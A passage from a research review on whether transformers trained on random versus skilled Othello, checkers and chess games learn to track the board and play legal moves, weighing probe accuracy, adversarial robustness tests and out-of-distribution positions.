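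Li and colleagues used the same kind of edit to test which tiles affect each network's predictions. They changed each tile in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the synthetic network, the tiles that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, those tiles usually mattered too, but so did many others across the board. One would expect this if good moves depend on more of the board than legal moves do. The result would mean that the championship network uses more of the board while representing it less accurately. But the evidence comes from a handful of example positions, and a less accurate probe makes the edits less precise, which could by itself make the pattern look more complicated.

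### The same networks, tested again

Vafa and colleagues applied their own metrics and detour tests to the two trained networks from Li and colleagues. The detour rows give the share of games that stayed legal to the end.

| Test | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| No detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
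| Random detours, 1% of moves | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random detours, 10% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Random detours, 50% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial detours, 10% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial detours, 50% | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The synthetic network does nearly as well as a perfect model on every row. Its compression score is far better than that of any taxi network in the same study, so random data can produce a model that treats different routes to the same state alike, at least in a world as regular as Othello. The championship network's scores are harder to interpret because several features of the tests put it at a disadvantage.

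The championship network could treat two histories of the same board almost identically and still get its compression score of 0.00. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of them had reached. Random games diverge fast, so most of these boards must come from the first several moves. The test used the same threshold as for the taxi models, but 30 complete Othello continuations contain roughly 1,600 moves, and a pair of histories can fail on any one of them. A pair has an even chance of passing only if fewer than about one move in 2,300 falls below the threshold. If there are ten legal moves, the synthetic network gives each a probability near 10%, well above the threshold. A network that imitates strong players gives many weak moves a probability close to 1%, where a tiny difference between the two histories is enough for a failure.

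The distinction scores have the problem already described for skilled data, because a legal move that champions avoid can get a probability below 1% and count as rejected. The precision of 0.65 and recall of 0.27 are still better than the untrained network's 0.02 and 0.14.

The detour test doesn't depend on a threshold. Without detours, the network scored perfectly, even though an error rate of 5.17% per move should leave only about 4% of 60-move games fully legal. This is probably because Vafa and colleagues always played the network's top prediction, which produces the same game every time from the same starting point. The perfect score may therefore describe a single line of play that the network had learned well. With detours at 1% of moves, about 55% of games would have no detour. If all of those stayed legal, the measured score of 0.66 implies that only about a quarter of the games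 with a detour did.

Vafa and colleagues write of this result that the network "fails immediately", but Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) found a less severe failure in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. They ran the championship network on 1,000 random games, and its predicted next move was legal 95% of the time on average. Accuracy was lowest between about 10 and 30 moves into the game, and after 15 moves it was 88%. They suggest that the network may get through the opening on memorised statistics, since there are few legal moves then.

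Small error rates compound over a game. When detours replace 10% of the moves in a 60-move game, the network chooses the other 54 or so. If each choice is legal 95% of the time, the whole game stays legal with probability 0.95⁵⁴, or about 0.06, close to the measured 0.05. The same error rate does not explain the results with more detours. When detours replace 50% of the moves, the network chooses only about 30, so about a fifth of games should stay legal, but Vafa and colleagues measured 1%. The network probably errs more often in these hybrid games than in purely random ones, perhaps because they look enough like championship play to trigger familiar but illegal moves.

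### Too few games, or the wrong kind?

These results don't show whether the championship network does worse because its games are skilled or because it trained on fewer of them. Readers on the forum LessWrong noticed this problem early. The post *Large language models learn to represent the world*, which summarizes the work by Li and colleagues, first suggested that the network was too small to learn both legal moves and strategy. Its author later called this a substantial error and concluded that the difference was mostly due to the much larger synthetic dataset.

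A rival explanation, raised in the discussion under *Large language models learn to represent the world*, is that many legal moves never occur in high-level games, which leaves the rules ambiguous. The post's author reasonably replied that a network that mistook bad moves for illegal ones would have rules that were too strict, so its top prediction would still be legal. The championship network has the opposite fault, since about one in 19 of its top predictions is illegal. Another commenter pointed out that a network could have the rules exactly right and still make such errors if it misplaced some discs, because it has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves each time. That seems a plausible source of many of the errors, since the probe's reading of the board has about six tiles wrong. Rohekar and colleagues found related evidence by inferring, from the attention patterns in the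 last layer, which moves depend on which earlier ones. The network is more likely to play legally when that structure is clear.

The figures from Rohekar and colleagues also support the size explanation. The championship network predicts legal moves about 95% of the time on random games and, if Li and colleagues scored it on championship games, about as often on those. If its main problem were that champions visit only a narrow set of positions, it should do much better on their games than on random ones. The two averages come from different teams and different mixtures of positions, so the match may be partly luck, but it is hard to reconcile with a network that does well on championship games and poorly on others.

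Li and colleagues did not run the obvious experiment of training the same network on 112,000 random games, an omission the LessWrong post's author called unfortunate. Later work has mostly kept using large synthetic datasets. *MetaOthello* (2026), for example, trains networks on several variants of the rules, with 20 million games for each.

Baldwin did compare training sets of equal size, though neither came from skilled players. One network trained on 5 million games of uniformly random moves. The other trained on 5 million games by artificial players that each chose the legal move nearest to a particular corner of the board 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. Each network predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions in held-out games of the kind it was trained on. The network trained on biased play predicted legal moves in 98.6% of positions in the uniformly random games.

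With the amount of data fixed, the behaviour policy still affected the error rate. On random games, the biased network had an error rate of 1.4%, about seven times the uniform network's 0.2%. If errors were independent, the biased network would complete about 43% of 60-move random games without an error, compared with 89% for the uniform network. This difference is far smaller than the one in the original comparison, where the error rates were 0.01% and 5.17%.

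Baldwin's players are a mild test, because about a fifth of their moves are random. In a position with ten legal moves, even the least favoured has a 2% chance, so the data include almost every legal move. Champions avoid some moves much more consistently. A preference for one corner also isn't good strategy. The experiment shows that a strong habit matters little when mixed with some random moves, but it doesn't test what happens without them.

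Comparing Baldwin's uniform network with the synthetic network of Li and colleagues also gives a rough idea of how much the number of games matters. Baldwin's had an error rate of about 0.2% after 5 million games, and Li and colleagues' had 0.01% after 20 million. The error rate was therefore about twenty times higher with a quarter of the games, although the two teams also generated their games and trained their networks somewhat differently. The championship set is about 45 times smaller than Baldwin's, so an error rate of several percent would not be surprising for a network trained on it, regardless of who played the games.

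The number of games probably explains most of the difference in legal moves, and the source of the games explains a smaller part. This is my best reading of the evidence, and it would have to be tested directly.

A linear probe could identify the player's favourite corner from the activations of Baldwin's biased network with up to 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on the network trained on uniform play, because the preference can be inferred from the discs on the board. The difference suggests that the biased network may represent the type of player separately from the board, as an optimal predictor of such games should. Its representation of the board was still easy to read and edit. But when Baldwin tried to edit the player's preference, the board representation changed too, and later layers gradually restored it, so the two kinds of information were not cleanly separate.

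Chess allows a better test, because billions of human games are online. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) started from the hypothesis that the Othello network trained on human games did poorly because its data set was small, and used 16 million human chess games. Balogh and Jelasity compared chess data sets of equal size, training on either 500,000 curated games or 500,000 random games.

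### Checkers, where the order reverses

In checkers, transformers learned to make legal moves better from a small set of human games than from a much larger set of random ones. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks on either 22,607 human games or 16 million random ones, about 700 times as many, to predict game records one character at a time. They then had each network generate 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first mistake in each. The eight-layer network trained on human games produced 4,808 legal moves, and practically all of its games were legal throughout. The one trained on random games produced only around 100, or about one a game.

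This isn't good evidence that human games teach the rules better. Both networks trained for 600,000 steps on batches of 100 sequences. If each sequence was one game, the human-trained network trained on each of its games nearly 2,700 times, and the random-trained network on each of its games fewer than four times. A network could get a perfect score on this test by repeating human games it had memorised, because it never has to continue a game it did not choose. The random-trained network had no such familiar games to repeat. Even so, losing track of the board doesn't explain why it made only one legal move a game, because the board has barely changed by then. Joshi and colleagues report that training on random games was much less stable and that they had limited computing power, so that network may not have finished learning to write moves.

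At the best layer, a linear probe correctly read 86.6% of the playable squares from the network trained on human games and 87.2% from the one trained on random games, compared with about 76% from a network with random weights. Probe accuracy was almost the same for the two trained networks, even though they differed as much as possible in whether they played legally.

### Local rules inside the random-play network

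*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an analysis from 2024, found that the synthetic Othello network, despite its near-perfect scores, appears to work out the board with many independent decision rules rather than one compact procedure. Each rule applies to a small part of the board. One might mark a particular tile as the opponent's when a certain move has been played and certain neighbouring tiles are occupied. Another might do the same for a tile a few spaces away, with no shared notion of a line of discs. The analysis could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm for updating the board, but the best guess was that it does not.

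One reason for this is that the network has only eight layers, while a person following a game record would update the board after each move, up to 59 times in a row. The network therefore has to combine evidence from many moves in parallel, as the transformers of Liu and colleagues did with simpler automata. One commenter on the analysis argued that a collection of rules that raise or lower the evidence for each tile's state may be close to the best such a network can do.

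Together, these rules produce an accurate board, so they are not shortcuts that ignore the world state. But the network's competence depends on whether the rules cover the positions it meets, and random play determined which positions those were. The tests of the synthetic network described above used random games or games that the network itself helped to produce. Championship games would be the natural place to look for boards that its rules don't cover, just as random games were for the network trained on championship games.

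## How does the source of chess games affect how well a model tracks the board?

The Othello results did not show whether the source or the number of games made the difference. Chess has many human games, so researchers have used them to test whether a network can learn the board from skilled play alone. More recently, they have compared skilled and random games in similar amounts.

### Learning the board from human games

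Toshniwal and colleagues trained networks on up to 200,000 games from Millionbase, a collection of high-quality games. They tested each network on 1,000 positions from unseen games, each 51 to 100 moves into the game, counting each player's turn as one move. Given the starting square of the next move, the network chose a legal destination 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000 and 97.7% after 200,000.

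They also gave the network the squares of other pieces that could have moved. With 200,000 training games, the share of its predicted destinations that were legal fell to 91.9%, so the error rate more than tripled. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that these pieces have legal moves but often no sensible ones, and the training games contain mostly sensible moves.

The network could usually still locate these pieces. In one variant, Toshniwal and colleagues inserted a letter for the type of piece before 15% of the moves in the training games, so that they could prompt the network with N, for example, and see where it placed a knight. When prompted with a type of piece other than the one the player actually moved, this network gave a correct location 99.6% of the time but a legal destination only 93.1% of the time. Some of the illegal destinations may come from misplacing other pieces that block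 the way, but the gap is what we would expect if expert games contain little evidence about pointless moves.

Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* used 16 million games from the online chess site Lichess. A linear probe on his 16-layer network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, which is about one error in every four boards. A probe on an untrained network identified 74.7%. The trained network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. These results show that a model can learn to track the board accurately without training on random games.

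Karvonen also trained networks on games by the chess engine Stockfish, as he describes in an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*. The Stockfish-trained network played 100 to 200 rating points better than the Lichess-trained one, but Karvonen measured strength in games against Stockfish, which may have favored the network trained on its games. He did not compare the two networks' board representations in depth. The Stockfish set also included a small share of games against an opponent that moved at random, which he added to try to make the network more robust.

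### Twenty-four networks and five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity, whose work the machine learning conference ICLR accepted in 2026, made a much broader comparison. They trained 12-layer transformers on six sets of games:

- 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games
- 500,000 Millionbase games
- about 8 million Stockfish games and 16 million Lichess games, both from Karvonen's collection

They removed all games longer than 150 moves. Few human games last that long, but many random games do, so the random sets contain only the shorter ones.

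Balogh and Jelasity trained four networks on each set. Next-token training used the player's move as the target, as usual. Legal-move training, which they call the probability distribution objective, used all the legal moves in each position. For the first half of a move, the target gave equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and for the second half, to every square the chosen piece could reach. They then repeated both kinds of training with a joint probe, a linear probe trained together with the network, which also pushed the network to keep the board readable in its last layer.

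Each network played Black against five opponents. The first made random legal moves. The second played the legal move to which the network assigned the highest probability for White. The third used adversarial detours, a method Balogh and Jelasity took from Vafa and colleagues, and played the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The fourth, the board-state opponent, chose the move that caused the largest error in the probe's reading of the board. The fifth, the illegal-move search, looked one step ahead for the move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

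The games started from 1,000 ten-move openings in the network's own training data, and the network always played its top prediction. An attack succeeded if the network made an illegal move or ended the game at the wrong time. The table gives the results for next-token training, along with the legal-move rate on unseen games from the same source as the training set. The last column is for a version of the search that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies.

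| Training games | Legal-move rate | Random opponent | Network's own moves | Illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100.0% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.4% | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% |

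None of the networks was sound, though training on more games made them more robust, whether the games were random or skilled. The networks trained on the large skilled sets were much more robust than the one trained on the large random set, the reverse of the Othello result. The original search succeeded in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games and in about 39% against the Lichess network. For adversarial detours, the rates were 51.6% and about 6%. These two networks have almost identical legal-move rates, so that measure doesn't reveal the difference.

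With 500,000 games from each source, the gap was much smaller. The Millionbase network did better against the random opponent and worse against its own preferred moves. The search defeated both networks every time. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the whole comparison with LLaMA, a newer transformer design. The Lichess network again resisted better than the network trained on 10 million random games, although the original search now defeated the Lichess network in 65.9% of games.

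### Reading the board with probes

The probe results also seem to favour skilled games. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes read correctly in unseen games. Occupied squares are those that hold a piece or that the probe labels as holding one. Accuracy on these squares matters more, because a probe can get many of the others right by predicting "empty".

| Training games | All squares | Occupied squares | Occupied squares, joint probe |
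|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 | 95.5 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 90.1 | 74.7 | 96.8 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 96.4 | 88.6 | 100.0 |
| 16 million Lichess | 97.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |

At equal size, the Millionbase probe is almost 15 points better on occupied squares. But each probe was applied to games from its own network's source, and human boards are easier to guess. After 20 moves of a human game, many pawns are still on their starting squares and the kings have usually either castled or not moved, while the pieces in a random game are more scattered. Without an untrained network's score on each kind of game, we cannot tell how much of the gap reflects what the networks learned.

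Random games are also longer, averaging 97 moves compared with 75 for Millionbase, and all the probes get worse at locating pieces as a game goes on. A network could track the board equally well and still get a lower score when the games are long and the pieces are hard to guess.

The gap between the two sources nearly disappears with the joint probes. When the training includes the true board as a label, a network can learn to predict it from either source, and with millions of games it does so almost perfectly.

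### Whether the network uses that board

Balogh and Jelasity added the joint probe hoping that a more accurate board representation would lead to more legal moves, but it made almost no difference. With 10 million random games, the joint probe was practically 100% accurate on all squares, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary probe. The legal-move rate stayed at 99.9%, and the original search still succeeded in 97.6% of games.

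The board-state opponent was also weak, even though it caused large errors in the probe's reading. It defeated the network trained on 10 million random games 54.1% of the time and the Lichess network about 6% of the time. A misread board explains only a small part of the illegal moves this opponent forced, since only 14.4% of those by the random-game network and 19.3% of those by the Lichess network would have been legal on the probe's board.

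To examine the connection more directly, Balogh and Jelasity compared two gradients at the last layer. If $x$ is the vector of last-layer activations, these are

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_B, \qquad g_{NT} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{NT},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the probe's error and $\mathcal{L}_{NT}$ is the network's prediction error. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to $x$ would increase that error fastest. The cosine distance between them is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Across all 24 networks, the average distance was between 0.966 and 1.000. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation and that the board has no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

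The gradients are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The probe's gradient depends on which squares the probe classifies with low confidence, while the prediction gradient depends on the move the player made, which is chosen by chance in a random game. The two gradients could therefore be at right angles even in a network that computes every legal move from its internal representation of the board.

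The choice of layer also matters. Karvonen tested whether his network's representation of the board affects its moves by deleting a piece it was about to move from its activations. He subtracted the direction that the probe associated with that piece, then checked whether the network's new moves were legal on a board without it. In his 8-layer network, the share of legal moves rose from 41.0% without the edit to 90.4% when he edited several middle and late layers.

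After the edit, the share of the network's moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.8% to 81.8%, because the network moved other pieces onto squares that were still occupied there. If the edit had only stopped the network from moving the deleted piece, the new moves would have remained legal.

When Karvonen edited a single layer, the success rate reached 85.5% at the fifth layer but only 42.5% at the last, barely above the 41.0% without an edit. Balogh and Jelasity put all their probes on the last layer. Their networks may choose a move using a board in the middle layers, while the copy left in the last layer no longer affects anything. That would explain why the two results differ, although Karvonen's network also differed in size and in how it represented moves. Neither result shows that random or skilled games make a network more likely to use its board, because Karvonen edited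 only networks trained on human games, and Balogh and Jelasity's gradients were nearly perpendicular for every source of games.

### Random openings

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network resisted attack because its games stayed close to familiar ones, so they started it from random openings absent from its training data. The original search's success rate rose from about 39% of games with familiar openings to 66.7% after 10 random moves by each player, 78.5% after 20, and 86.4% after 30. The random opponent's success rate rose from 10.7% to 49.5% with the longest openings. They conclude that the network has not learned the general rules for how one position leads to another.

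They attribute its earlier success to skilled games concentrating probability on a few good moves. Suppose ten pieces can move, and a network trained on random games gives each of their squares a probability near 10%. An illegal square then needs only a little more than 10% to become the top prediction. If a network trained on human games gives one of those squares 60%, an illegal square needs more than 60%. Two networks that are equally uncertain about the board could therefore make illegal moves at very different rates.

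A second set of tests supports this explanation. Balogh and Jelasity had each network sample from its four most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the top one. From familiar openings, the search's success rate against the Lichess network rose from about 39% to 65.4%, while its rate against the network trained on 10 million random games stayed about the same, at 95.8%. When the networks were trained on 500,000 games from each source, the random opponent defeated the random-trained network 96.3% of the time and the Millionbase network 95.4% of the time, so the Millionbase network's advantage shrank from 13 percentage points to 0.9.

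A random opening can also change how strong a player the network imitates. Karvonen's 16-layer network scored 69.6% against the weakest level of Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% after 20 random moves. A probe for player strength classified 99.4% of games with random openings as played by weak players. When Karvonen added a direction associated with strong play to the activations, the score rose to 43.2%. Random openings don't generally hurt the stronger side, since one level of Stockfish scored 81.2% against a weaker level with or without them.

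Much of the drop in Karvonen's test therefore came from the model imitating weak play. Something similar may have happened to the Lichess network of Balogh and Jelasity. If a random opening makes its predictions less concentrated, an illegal move can more easily become the top choice, even when the network tracks the board as well as before. Longer openings also make the attack start later in the game, and there is no matching test with human openings of 60 moves. The later start affects the result for 10 random moves a side the least, and even there the attack's success rate rose by 28 points.

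Random openings reduced the Lichess network's advantage but mostly did not reverse it. Even after the longest random openings, four of the five opponents succeeded less often against the Lichess network than against the network trained on 10 million random games, which started from its usual random openings. The fifth opponent, which used the network's own preferred moves, succeeded 35.1% of the time against the Lichess network and 17.2% against the other.

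### Long games and false endings

A second explanation for that advantage is that some networks play longer games, which give them more chances to fail. Against a random opponent, the Lichess network's games lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, presumably because it often checkmated quickly, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games.

Balogh and Jelasity also separate illegal moves from false endings, in which the network wrongly declares the game over. The table shows how often the random opponent forced each kind of error. The last column shows the number of illegal moves divided by the approximate number of moves the network made.

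| Training games | All failures | Illegal moves | False endings | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 15 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 22 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 1.7 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 4.7 |
| 16 million Lichess | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.9 |

For the network trained on 10 million random games, the two kinds of error add up to 25.7%, but the total is 67.3%. The unexplained part is large only where games run long, so the other failures probably came after move 150, when many of the networks become very unreliable. Balogh and Jelasity take this unreliability as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract board. A simpler explanation is that these networks use a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for places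 beyond the longest game.

The Lichess network's advantage against a random opponent almost disappears when false endings and late failures are excluded. It made about 1.9 illegal moves per 1,000, compared with 1.7 for the network trained on 10 million random games. At 500,000 games, the random-trained network made fewer illegal moves than the Millionbase network but more false endings. Their total failure rates were 24 and 25 per 1,000 moves. The two networks were also about equally easy to push into an error, which suggests that half a million skilled games give about as much usable evidence about the rules as half a million random ones.

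False endings matter even more for the illegal-move search. It succeeded in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, with 44.5 points coming from illegal moves and 50.2 from false endings. Against the Lichess network, it succeeded in only about 39% of games in total. If all of those successes came from illegal moves, the gap in illegal moves could be as small as 6 points. It could also be larger, because a false ending stops a game in which an illegal move might have followed.

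A false ending still breaks the rules, but it is partly a result of how the training games end. Every game in the random sets ends by rule, for example in checkmate or stalemate. About 70% of the Lichess games and 94% of the Millionbase games end early, usually because a player resigns. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether networks could recognise the end of games that finished in checkmate or stalemate without declaring an end too soon. The network trained on 10 million random games succeeded 68.1% of the time, the Lichess network 31.2% and the Millionbase network 3.9%. The Stockfish network succeeded 25.1% of the time, even though all of its training games end by rule, so early resignations don't fully explain the differences. Random play seems to train networks better to recognise real endings, but a network that predicts endings more readily may also be easier to trick into predicting false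 ones.

### The same targets on different positions

Legal-move training isolates the effect of coverage better than next-token training does. Random and skilled games contain different positions, and under next-token training they also give the network different moves to predict. Legal-move training sets the targets by the same rule for both kinds of game, so the main remaining difference is in the positions.

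The overall success rates hide the result. The random opponent defeated the network trained on 10 million random games 87.4% of the time and the Lichess network 91.4%, which makes legal-move training look harmful. But these networks learn no preference for good moves, so they rarely finish a game, and most of their failures come around or after move 150. The rate of illegal moves per 1,000 is more informative:

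| Training games | Next-token training | Legal-move training |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 15 | 19 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 22 | 40 |
| 10 million random | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 16 million Lichess | 1.9 | 2.3 |

With legal-move training, networks trained on random games made less than half as many illegal moves as those trained on a similar number of positions from skilled games. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the Lichess set contains more moves (1.14 billion) than the largest random set (0.97 billion). The networks trained on random games also had the lowest illegal-move rates when White played the network's own preferred moves: 2.6 per 1,000 for 10 million random games, 6.3 for Stockfish and 5.7 for Lichess.

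This is the study's best evidence that training on a wide range of positions helps a network follow the rules. It also fits the prediction that learning all the legal moves cannot make up for a lack of training on positions that the players never reached. However, when both sides play without a plan, the game soon looks random, so the test favours networks trained on random games.

Balogh and Jelasity did not run the opposite test, which would start the random-trained networks from human openings of 30 moves per side. Random play almost never reaches such positions. If those networks failed there as often as the Lichess network fails after random openings, we couldn't say that either source covers chess better in general, only that each covers the kinds of positions it produces. Balogh and Jelasity have released all 48 networks and the separately trained probes as *chess-models*, so anyone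 could run this test without training a new network.

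## Can a model trained on human chess follow positions that no human game would reach?

Even Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess network was much easier to push into illegal moves after random openings. To play legally from a list of moves, a network must track the board and know which moves are legal in the current position. Other researchers have tested these abilities separately by training networks on human games and testing them on positions that people would almost never reach.

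### Keeping the board up to date

Walker and Lyons trained networks to track the state of a chess game, not to choose moves. The networks read a game one move at a time and output the whole state after each move as 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for everything else, including the two move counters. The training set contains 10 million Lichess games, with the correct labels after every move. A state counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right.

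Walker and Lyons trained a transformer and three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), each in four sizes from about 3 to 40 million parameters. They tested the networks on 10,000 human games from the month after the training games, on 10,000 random legal games played to the end, and on the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The table gives the percentage of states that the largest networks got exactly right. The last column counts only the 64 squares.

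| Network | Human games | Random, human lengths | Random, full length | Random, full length, squares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.25 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.97 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.08 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.44 |

Random games run much longer than human games because random players rarely force checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, human games last 69 moves on average and random games 328, so more than three-quarters of the states in the full-length random games come after move 69, where the networks had much less training. Cutting the random games to human lengths removes between 87% (SLiCE) and 97% (Gated DeltaNet) of the gap between human and random games.

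Many of the late errors also involve the counters rather than the board. Gated DeltaNet gets more boards right than the transformer or SLiCE, but it has the lowest exact score on full-length games and gets both counters right only 65.92% of the time. Few human games last long enough to include high move numbers, so this is probably due to a gap in the training labels. Between moves 500 and 520, no network gets a single state exactly right, although each still gets 93 to 97% of the individual labels right.

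Length matching does not completely isolate the effect of length, because a position after 300 random moves is also stranger than one after 60. Length matching also gives a lot of weight to the first 20 moves, where the networks were almost perfect. Between moves 80 and 100 of the full-length random games, a stage that many human games reach, the networks were exact only 86.5 to 96.0% of the time.

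A gap remains after length matching. The networks get only 0.97 to 3.40% of states wrong in length-matched random games, but that is roughly 30 to 100 times the 0.01 to 0.05% they get wrong in human games. They follow about 99% or more of the human games without an error, compared with 74 to 89% of the random ones.

Unfamiliar moves can't explain the lower accuracy on random games, because all 1,968 distinct moves in those games also occur in the training games. Memorised positions can't explain the scores on human games either, because the networks are still exact at least 99.93% of the time on human positions that never occur in the training games. The networks seem to have learned ways of updating the board that work on new human games but are less reliable on random ones. One plausible reason is that a move names only two squares, so the network has to work out which piece moved. In human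 games it can often infer this from common patterns of play, since a piece that goes from g1 to f3 early on is almost always a knight. In a random game, it may have to trace a piece through a long series of aimless moves.

Training networks directly on the board state seems to help a great deal, because every wrong square adds to the loss, whether or not it affects which moves are good. On length-matched random games, the largest networks trained this way get at least 99.95% of the labels right, while Karvonen's probe got 99.6% of squares right on human games. The labels do not eliminate the gap in accuracy between human and random games, though, because they cover only positions that people reached.

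Testing only on human games would have missed most of this. At about 18 million parameters, all four networks get at least 99.85% of human states exactly right, but their scores on length-matched random games range from 92.51 to 98.06%. A simpler version of SLiCE updates each number in its memory without mixing in the others. At the largest size, it scores 0.6 points lower than the full version on human games but 5.3 points lower on length-matched random games. How well a network trained on human games handles random ones therefore depends partly on its architecture, although Walker and Lyons trained each final network only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

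Walker and Lyons did not train any networks on random games, so their results don't show how much better such networks would do. A network can follow random boards, since Balogh and Jelasity's joint probe read practically every square correctly after training on 10 million random games.

### Knowing the legal moves when the board is visible

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed the need to track the board by giving their network each position as a line of text. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from ordinary players' games on Lichess. The target for each position was the best move according to Stockfish, so the moves were about as skilled as training data can be.

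The training data excluded every position that can arise only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of the same side on squares of the same colour. The network's top move was legal in all 1,000 ordinary test positions. It was legal in 97.2% of positions with too many pieces of one type, and in 97.6% of those where one side had two bishops on the same colour of square. The most extreme test used boards with two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights. On these boards, 90.2% of the moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice.

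The network also generalised well on puzzles, which usually have only one good move. It found Stockfish's move in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of puzzles with the excluded kinds of position. In the second group, only four of its 1,000 moves were illegal. All four moved a pinned piece, which must stay in place to shield its own king.

The results on Chess960 starting positions, which shuffle the pieces behind the pawns, are weaker evidence than they look. The network's first move was legal in 96.5% of the 959 unfamiliar arrangements, but in 851 of them it was an ordinary pawn move, which is legal wherever the other pieces stand. Of the remaining 108 first moves, 34 were illegal.

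Full games give a better idea of what carries over. Besides Chess960, Mészáros and colleagues tested Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The engines in the table are weakened versions of Stockfish or, for Horde, of a related engine.

| Game | Legal moves | Score against engines | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 1550 |
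| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 1178 |

The model's knowledge of the rules carried over to Chess960 and Horde much better than its skill did. Even so, if its errors were independent and it made 40 moves per game, it would make at least one illegal move in about 3% of standard games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games.

The network's Lichess rating did not fall in Chess960, but its score against engines did. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that engines search in the same way from any starting position, while people can no longer rely on memorised openings. This explanation fits an earlier result in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which supplied the data for their study. In that paper, a network with 9 million parameters was rated 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960 against bots.

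Showing a model the board does not by itself ensure that it plays legal moves in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose language models the board in the same notation and asked for the best move. At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 0.2% and 2.2% of well-known opening positions. After ten random moves by each side, the rates were 8.2% and 17.0%. With the pieces placed at random, they were 51.6% and 72.0%, though Claude's rate was 54.3% when answers that hit a length limit were excluded. The amount of chess in these models' training data is unknown. The network of Mészáros and colleagues, trained on hundreds of millions of chess positions, made far fewer illegal moves on comparably strange boards.

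### Playing legally from the moves alone

Allie, a chess program introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), is a transformer with 355 million parameters, trained on 91 million fast Lichess games. Its input contains the moves so far, the players' ratings and the time limits, but never the board, so it has to both track the board and apply the rules.

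In random games, Allie's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, compared with 100.0% in human games. The Othello network trained on championship games scored about 95% on random games, but Allie had roughly 800 times as many training games and was much larger. Zhang and colleagues also sampled games about equally from each skill level, so Allie trained on many beginners' games, which probably contain more odd positions than experts' games.

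Allie did worse when the player to move was in check, meaning the king is under attack and the next move must stop the attack. In these positions, its top move was legal 96.6% of the time in random games and 100.0% of the time in human games. It gave illegal moves a total probability of 4.1% in random games and 0.2% in human games. Even if only 2% of the random positions were checks, they would account for about two-thirds of Allie's illegal top moves. Like the pinned pieces, checks require a network to detect an attack that may come from the other side of the board.

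Allie's average is also weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent that searches for its errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against one.

Human games contain many checks, so Allie's errors show what happens when checks take unfamiliar forms. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained transformers of four sizes only on the moves of Lichess games without any checks, about 9% of all games, and tested them at the first check of 1,704 other games.

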